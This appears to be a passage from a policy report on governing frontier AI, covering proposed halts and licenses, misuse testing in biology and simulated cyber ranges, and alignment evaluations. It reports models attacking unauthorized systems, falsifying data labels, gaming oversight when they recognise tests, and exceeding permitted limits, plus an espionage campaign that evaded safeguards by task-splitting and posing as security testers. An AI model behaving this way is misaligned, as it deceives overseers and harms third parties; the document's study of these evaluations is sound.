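The halt might last for decades. Conditions for ending it could include years of success in alignment research, a consensus that the resulting methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues want to stop well before models become dangerous, because once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors have to police its use as well as any new training.

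### How inspectors would check

Verification depends mainly on tracking chips, which are expensive, specialized and made by few companies. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through supply records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and the coalition would track new chips as they were produced. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The H100 was a leading AI chip of 2023, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would need physical access to check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

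Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, so someone cheating could not easily complete a banned run on one small cluster. But they would reach 10^22 in about a week, so a run that only needed approval would be much easier to hide.

Research is harder to inspect than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of secret research. The coalition would respond to violations first with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and countries could then disrupt a project in other ways.

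### Would a halt reduce misuse?

Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly because of misalignment, but a halt would also limit misuse by preventing new models that are better at cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would give hospitals and other defenders years to prepare. Existing models would keep their abilities, so they would still need filters and customer checks, and DNA suppliers would still need to screen orders.

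They do not think defenses alone would be enough, because a biological weapon may be much cheaper to use than to defend against, and attackers may get new AI before defenders have finished their repairs. That is a fair objection to relying on resilience alone, but someone worried only about misuse would probably not choose a decades-long halt, because vetted access and secure weights could provide much of the same protection and keep more of the benefits.

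### A license that no one can earn yet

A license could set a standard so demanding that no uncontrollable system could meet it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, takes this approach in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). It sorts systems by how many of three properties they have to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. By its count, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has one, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 has two. It would treat a system with all three as AGI.

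| System | Needed before training | Needed before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| Strong in two | Registration | Official approval of a numerical estimate that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Official certification of a mathematical proof that the system meets its safety requirements |
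| Above 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 per second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

For AGI, the proof would have to cover cybersecurity, resistance to malicious users, and controllability, including that the system will never resist being turned off. A company that supplied this proof could deploy its system, so the requirement is formally a license. But the institute itself says that nobody has any idea how to control AGI, so for now the requirement would work as a ban.

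The institute hopes that AI will soon write software along with a proof that the software meets its specification. This has become more plausible since the institute published its standards, because AI has become much better at mathematics. Someone would still have to define "controllable" exactly, and a proof would cover only what the definition covers, so a system proven to obey its off switch might still persuade its operators not to use it.

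Even the requirement for systems strong in two properties is demanding. The institute compares it to the standard for American nuclear plants, which must show an annual meltdown risk below one in a million. Examiners would need about three million tasks without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that an AI system fails in fewer than one in a million tasks. They gave Heron 400 tasks. Heron can also work alone for days, so it would presumably count as AGI, and no number of passed tests would replace the proof.

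An American bill would combine a ban, a pause and a license. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it on September 23, 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

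The bill defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms humans in most domains or is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, according to the sponsors' announcement (reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). Like ControlAI's prohibitions, the ban would require officials to measure a system's capabilities but not to judge whether it is aligned.

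### A limit that rises with safety

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more flexible limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond their understanding. Altman and Brockman therefore want limits on how far AI may exceed people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The test for the first limit would be monitorability, meaning how well people can observe what a model is doing.

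OpenAI had paused its most capable training in September, at what it called "a real competitive cost". A shared limit would keep rivals from taking advantage of such a pause. But Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) points out that the proposal includes no number, deadline or arbiter and gives government no role. Competitors who agree to slow down may also be sued. Infobae reports that in September four subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's AI division over an alleged pact to restrain improvements to their products. Companies following a limit set by law would face less legal risk.

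Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, used alongside other tests, as the measure. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is, on average, about the tokens that actually come next in text it has not trained on. Suppose it gave two successive tokens in the text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, and the square root of that is 1/4, the geometric mean of the two probabilities. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

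Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports losses on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Assuming these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 while the models went from fluent conversation to solving open problems.

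Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks nobody may be testing for them. A limit on loss would apply even to dangers that no examiner had thought of. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough, for instance with a successor to today's practice of reading models' written reasoning. He set no value or date for that limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

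### What perplexity leaves out

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks and can make it much more capable without changing the loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures Kaplan gave for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index created by the research group Epoch AI.

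| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart.

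Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Most benchmarks reward a good score, which takes work to achieve, but under this limit a developer would want a bad one. Honest developers' measurements might also differ, since they use different data and divide text into tokens differently.

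Finally, a limit on pretraining could make misalignment worse, because it would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning more likely than pretraining to produce misalignment, since a flawed task can reward cheating. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training tasks and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

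These are strong objections to a limit based on loss alone, but not to capability limits in general. Kaplan would also track what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. He supports a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested an initial 60 to 90 days, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, and would let regulators block models that pass capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety. That is close to licensing and has the original problem that someone must decide whether safety has improved enough. Scores for finished models also arrive too late to prevent the model from being built, which is what Scher and colleagues most want to do.

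### Would a halt be worth its cost?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because people would lose its benefits. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The Future of Life Institute replies that specialized tools could deliver almost all the benefits. AlphaFold is a good example, but researchers have to know which tool to build, and the model behind OpenAI's recent mathematics was not specialized.

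Suppose advanced AI would save five million lives a year, so that a 20-year halt would cost 100 million. If the halt cut the chance of human extinction from 10 percent to 5 percent, it would save an expected 400 million of the roughly eight billion people now alive. If it cut the chance only from 10 percent to 9 percent, it would save 80 million, fewer than it cost. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and few people would disagree. But the case for a halt also depends on how much of that risk the halt would remove, particularly if some countries cheated. (Counting future generations would favor the halt much more.)

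Verification may also get harder. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but warn that new training methods could undermine it. Reinforcement learning is already awkward for inspectors because much of its computing goes into having a model attempt tasks, which may look a lot like ordinary use.

A country that halts could also be overtaken by rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so their plan needs both countries. A modest slowdown is less risky. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States would probably lose part of its lead but not all of it, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. No lead would last through a halt of decades. The Future of Life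 Institute argues that uncontrollable AGI would threaten the country that built it more than any adversary could, so no country would gain by defecting. That argument would persuade a government that accepted the premise, but one that put the chance of losing control at 5 percent might take the risk.

A halt would be unnecessary if safety methods improved quickly enough. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, think that with the right preparation people might manage the risks of automated AI research even while capabilities advance faster than today. They still want the government to prepare now in case it needs to slow AI progress. AI might do much of the safety research itself, but Scher and colleagues argue that the first systems able to help may be too weak to solve the problem, and may be misaligned themselves, so nobody could safely rely on their answers. Pachocki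 expects AI to help with alignment, but probably not fast enough to keep up with the pretraining progress AI could make possible.

Ending a halt would involve a similar difficulty. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems more capable than any their agreement would allow. Researchers could succeed on weaker systems for decades and still not know whether their methods would work on stronger ones. To end the halt, governments would have to extrapolate from weaker systems, though with far more research to draw on than a licensing agency would have today.

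## How well tests measure the danger of misuse

A licensing agency, a verifier and anyone enforcing a capability limit would all need to know how much a model could help someone who wants to do harm. Measuring this directly would mean giving the model to criminals and observing the harm they did, so examiners use substitutes such as written questions, laboratory exercises and simulated computer networks. These tests are now fairly good at showing that a model is dangerous but still poor at showing that it isn't.

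### From an imagined attacker to a decision

Shah and colleagues describe the usual way of inferring the danger of misuse from tests. Analysts first imagine a plausible attacker, including their skills, the steps that lead to the harm and the likely damage. They then choose tasks that represent the steps where a model might help, and set a threshold score at which misuse becomes a realistic possibility. Examiners test the model on these tasks with its safeguards switched off, since an attacker might find a way around them. If the model scores below the threshold, the developer needs no special safeguards against that attacker. Otherwise, the developer adds safeguards, and a red team (people acting as attackers) tries to get past them.

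A real attacker may try much harder than the red team. To compensate, Shah and colleagues suggest telling the red team exactly how the safeguards work, or weakening the safeguards during the test. They also want the red team to be separate from the people who built the safeguards, because the builders may overlook the same weaknesses again when they test.

The developer can then argue either that the model cannot give dangerous help or that its safeguards will keep such help from attackers. The first argument fails if the tasks left out something important, or if attackers get more out of the model than the examiners did. The second fails if attackers find a trick that the red team missed, or steal the weights. Shah and colleagues say that red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that researchers still have to work out how this difficulty relates to the overall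 risk.

### Does AI help novices in a laboratory?

Early trials supported the argument from inability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants. Those with access to GPT-4 answered questions about creating biological threats at most slightly more accurately than those with access to the internet, and the difference could have been due to chance. The research organization RAND found no significant difference between attack plans people wrote with and without AI.

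Later models did much better on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of it, while recent models scored between 55 and 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Yet the models alone often did better than the novices using them. The results of a trial with human participants therefore depend on their skill with AI as well as on the AI itself, and a determined attacker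 could practice longer than they did.

The best evidence on physical laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use leading AI models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

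The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on some partial measures. In that group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

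So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect, so its result does not prove that AI doesn't help. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, the trial would have needed roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as it had.

According to METR (2026), an evaluation group whose researcher helped run the trial, the result still surprised most specialists and professional forecasters, and several lowered their estimates of the risk. A common explanation was tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn only by doing. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that this was only part of the explanation. They and a fourth colleague reread the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for a DNA assembly task. The original analysis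 counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, of whom only 12, or 21 percent, succeeded. But many had also requested wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 had tried a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 percent.

The models in the 2025 trial often gave bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence of what novices could do today. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak add in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest form of biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, which is a good reason not to rely on inexperience for protection. But basic skills are not trivial, as nearly a third of the AI group failed to grow cells in eight weeks.

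An agency could not run such a trial for every license application. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run. Four new frontier models came out during the laboratory work alone. METR proposes testing several models together about every six months, then using the results to check whether quicker written tests are reliable. This would work for models whose safeguards the developer can tighten later, but not for models whose weights have been published.

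Even a clear test result would need interpretation. In a survey described in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate a fivefold benefit from AI in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Nobody has data to check that estimate, but an agency setting a licensing threshold would have to make one like it.

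### Breaking into simulated networks

Computer attacks are easier to test because examiners can build a realistic target and let the model attack it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, does this with simulated networks it calls cyber ranges. In one of them, The Last Ones, taking over a corporate network requires a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

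Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reports that the model solved 73 percent of a separate set of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. But the network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI could conclude only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

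AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, and nobody deliberately left a way in. Two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed.

| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 in April 2026; 6 of 10 in later tests |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10; 3 of 10 in later tests |
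| Cooling Tower (an industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview | None in April 2026; 3 of 10 in later tests |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the later results for the easier ranges, and *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (Digital Watch) gives GPT-5.5's first result. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) gives the counts for Zero Energy. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

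Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the testers disabled the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and one important Windows defense was off. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, or that it could evade a capable security team.

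Other conditions made the test harder than an attack might be for a criminal using the models. Nobody guided the models during the test, and Help Net Security notes that a human partner, better software around the model or a larger budget could all improve the results. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

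This kind of test is best at establishing the minimum a model can do. Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with 95 percent confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra would solve Zero Energy at least 78 percent of the time under the same conditions. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with more time, better tools or another starting point. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the outside company Irregular, found meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. By December the same model had beaten a network that AISI considered hardened. Irregular was not necessarily wrong, because the two targets were different and the setup error helped the model. But an agency that had relied on the September finding to relax its conditions would have had to reconsider within three months.

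Thresholds also go out of date quickly, and a law that named particular tests would probably be obsolete before an agency had hired the staff to run them. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months, a rate at which the tasks become almost six times as long in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

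Cyber tests at least fit into a release schedule. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, shortly before its launch, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI published the results on December 1, about two weeks after the launch, so organizations that might have used the warning to prepare did not get it before the model was released.

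### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

Once a model has dangerous abilities, the case for releasing it depends on its safeguards. AISI's red teams have found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that works for almost any forbidden request, rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The extra time would discourage a casual user, but several hours is not long for a criminal group.

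Suppose the safeguards stop 99 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At the failure rate of Heron, the hypothetical model whose biology filter failed in two of fifty attempts, an attacker would need only 17 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

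Monitoring changes this calculation because each failed attempt can get the attacker flagged. Suppose a monitor flags 20 percent of blocked attempts and mistakenly flags one in 1,000 harmless requests. The table compares an attacker who makes up to 100 attempts from one account with an honest customer who sends 100 requests.

| Company's rule | Chance that the attacker succeeds | Chance that the honest customer loses the account |
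|---|---|---|
| No bans | 63% | 0% |
| Ban after one flag | 5% | 10% |
| Ban after three flags | 14% | 0.015% |

Banning users after one flag stops the most attackers but would also ban a tenth of honest customers. Waiting for three flags spares nearly all honest customers and still cuts an attacker's chance of success by more than three-quarters. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest restricting users who often trigger the monitors.

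A ban only works if the attacker can't easily come back. Under a one-flag rule, someone who opened 20 accounts would again have about a 63 percent chance of success. Under a three-flag rule, seven accounts would be enough. An agency that tested only the filter would miss this, so it should also examine how the company verifies identities and whether it can recognize a banned customer who returns.

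Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker learns from each refusal, and a universal jailbreak that works once can be shared and may keep working until the company blocks it. But if a filter reliably recognizes a particular subject, asking the same question a hundred times may gain nothing. Either situation can produce an average failure rate of 1 percent, so an agency needs to know which attempts succeeded and whether the red team could repeat them.

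One forbidden answer is also usually not enough to complete an attack. Biological misuse might require help with many steps, and each new request gives the monitor another chance to catch it. A single answer may matter more in a cyberattack, where one serious flaw can give an attacker access to a network. The same failure rate might therefore be acceptable for one danger and far too high for another.

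### Would testing have caught known misuse?

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target about 30 organizations, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The attackers split the operation into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was doing legitimate testing for a security company.

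A capability test of the model working alone might have been falsely reassuring. No model finished The Last Ones until Mythos Preview, about seven months after Anthropic detected the campaign. But the attackers didn't need a model that could do everything, because people chose the targets and made the difficult decisions, and only a few targets had to be vulnerable. If a method works against one organization in ten, an attacker who tries 30 has a 96 percent chance of getting into at least one. According to Help Net Security, AISI's Zero Energy test did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker either.

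A test of the safeguards would have had a better chance of revealing the danger, because posing as a security tester is an obvious trick that a competent red team would have tried. The agency could then have required closer monitoring or limited the agent to vetted customers, but refusing a license to every model with a known weakness would have meant licensing none. Testing before release could probably have warned of the campaign without preventing it. Anthropic detected it by monitoring use after release, and then banned the accounts.

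More recent attacks are harder to compare with tests. The Straits Times reports that AI-assisted attacks have targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack left some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions down for days. "AI-assisted" might mean that a model ran the whole operation or that it did a minor task, such as correcting the spelling in an email. To learn from such cases, an agency would need to know which model the attackers used, whether its safeguards were working, and what the attackers could have done without it.

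### The same skill for attackers and defenders

A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair it or a criminal exploit it. The British government is exploring how to use frontier models to defend public services, but it cautions that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use. In biology, knowing why a virus failed to grow may help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. A model's capability score is the same whether it is used to help or to harm, so an agency must also judge who should get access.

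Anthropic has dealt with this by offering one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Claude Mythos 5 lacked the relevant safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners, Anthropic said at their release. Version 5.1 followed the same pattern. According to R&D World, Anthropic gave selected American organizations access to Mythos 5.1 through an invitation-only life sciences program developed with the US government. When the public version's safeguards flag a request about life sciences research, it passes the request to a different model, Opus 5.

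The boundary between the two forms can move. Anthropic decided to let the public use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, while still blocking other risky requests. Defenders may well gain more from this than attackers, as they did from fuzzers, but anyone can read open-source code, including the code that hospitals and power companies use. A test can measure how well the model finds flaws, but not whether the owners will repair them before someone else finds them.

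Vetting also carries a risk that grows with the number of approved organizations. Suppose each one has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a thief or dishonest employee will misuse its access. The chance of at least one such case in a year is about 5 percent with 50 organizations and 63 percent with 1,000. A shorter list reduces this risk, but it leaves out small hospitals and local governments, which often have the weakest defenses. An agency could let a few approved security companies work for these hospitals and governments, which would spread the benefits without giving each one its own access.

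Restricted access also offers only temporary protection. Diario TI reports that Haigh expects open-weight models to reach the abilities seen in Zero Energy during 2027, and users can remove the safeguards from such models.

### What evidence a license would need

The obvious next step for biology is to repeat the 2025 trial with current models. Hong and colleagues have established how often novices succeed without AI, which experts had disputed. METR gives a 15-percentage-point gain as an example of a result that would clarify the implications for policy. A new trial of the same size would have a roughly 80 percent chance of detecting such a gain, but detecting a smaller one would require many more people. The new trial should also include trained biologists, who may be able to do much more with good advice. Trials with expert teams would be harder to run, partly because success at new research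 is harder to define. If written tests predicted the results of several such trials, an agency could reasonably rely on the tests for models released between trials.

Mathur reports that AISI plans to correct the setup error in its cyberattack tests and to test models from both outside and inside the network. Tests against a working security team, with and without a human helping the model, would show more about the danger to well-run organizations. They would also show whether AI improves defense as quickly as attack.

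The largest gap is in the evidence on safeguards. To compare real attacks with what the tests had predicted, an agency would need companies to report how many attempts and accounts attackers used, how long they went unnoticed, and whether the red team had already found the same trick. Gathering enough cases would take time. Even if examiners judged 30 models incapable of serious harm and none later contributed to any, the agency could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that such judgments are wrong less than about 10 percent of the time. That might be enough to excuse a model from some safeguards against ordinary fraud, but not from safeguards against a pandemic.

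## How well tests detect misalignment

A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown a skill it will still have after the test. Good behavior in a test doesn't carry over as reliably. Examiners want to know what a model would do if it had a real chance to escape its developer's control, or if it ran a company's computers for months with nobody watching. They can't create these situations for real just to see what happens, so they simulate them, and a capable model may notice the simulation.

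Examiners can make up for a weak ability test by giving the model better tools, more time or extra training until they are fairly sure they have seen the best it can do. Alignment tests have no real equivalent. If examiners keep adding pressure until the model misbehaves, they learn how it responds to pressure, which may be a poor guide to how it behaves the rest of the time.

### Two tests that disagree

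In many alignment evaluations, examiners give the model a task and leave open a forbidden way to finish it, called a honeypot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model in September, describes a honeypot test made from the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. To solve a problem, the model must break into an assigned target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI put a second flag in a neighboring system that was easier to break into but that the model was not authorized to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4 percent of attempts. GPT-6 Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned problem only 1.3 percent of the time.

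AISI ran a similar test, and the two models ranked in the opposite order. It gave them hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. The models could use that access to attack open-source software projects unrelated to the exercises, much as two models had tried to do on the live internet that summer, according to CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*. A model might invent a false identity, win the developers' trust with useful contributions, and then submit malicious code. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

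Both results may be correct. OpenAI did not train Astra on honeypots like its own, but it did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions on other tasks, and Astra may have learned to avoid some shortcuts and not others. The results also depend on how the instructions are worded. In the runs that OpenAI describes, Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was out of bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A misbehavior rate therefore describes a model in one situation, under one set of instructions. An agency would have judged Astra the safer model if it had used only OpenAI's honeypot, and the more dangerous one if it had used only AISI's test.

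### Models that recognize a test

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. They count the runs in which the model writes that it may be in a test. The table gives the figures from OpenAI's report, including those from Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra before its release.

| Model | Setting | Runs in which the reasoning mentioned a test |
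|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work | 9.6% |
| Several models | The real work on which OpenAI based the simulation | 0.76% |

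More realistic tests evidently reduce the problem but don't remove it, and newer models may be worse in this respect. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's report on it, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

All these figures are minimums, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down. Astra is unusually good at controlling what it writes. Financial Express reports that when OpenAI told it to modify its reasoning in some way, it complied in 60.9 percent of cases where the reasoning was of moderate length, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a future model mentioned tests less often, it could be recognizing fewer of them or just leaving that out of its reasoning.

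Noticing a test doesn't always change what a model does. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model, and "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. It has another model read the chain of thought to tell them apart, but acknowledges that this can't establish what caused the behavior. When OpenAI repeated one comparison without the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is decent evidence that Astra's better score isn't explained by cases where a model mentioned a test, but recognizing tests without mentioning them might still explain it.

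A model's awareness that it may be in a test also makes bad results ambiguous. In AISI's hacking test, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes spotted real errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nobody can get hurt, the test overstates the danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then exceeded their permitted limits on real systems. A model that behaves badly whenever it believes its environment is simulated is dangerous if that belief is sometimes wrong.

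Apollo had three days to test Astra. Given the short time and the high rates of awareness, it concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose a model behaves properly in 3,000 trials. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^3000. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.001, so the examiners can say with 95 percent confidence that the model fails no more than about once in 1,000 uses. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives approximately the same limit. A popular model might do 10 million tasks in a short time, and at that rate it would fail about 10,000 times.

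Apollo's results show why the number of trials matters. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. An examiner who gave Astra only 400 runs, as many as the hypothetical Heron had, would have had about an even chance of seeing no falsification. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. That result is still compatible with a falsification rate of 1 in 6,700, which would mean about 1,500 failures in 10 million uses.

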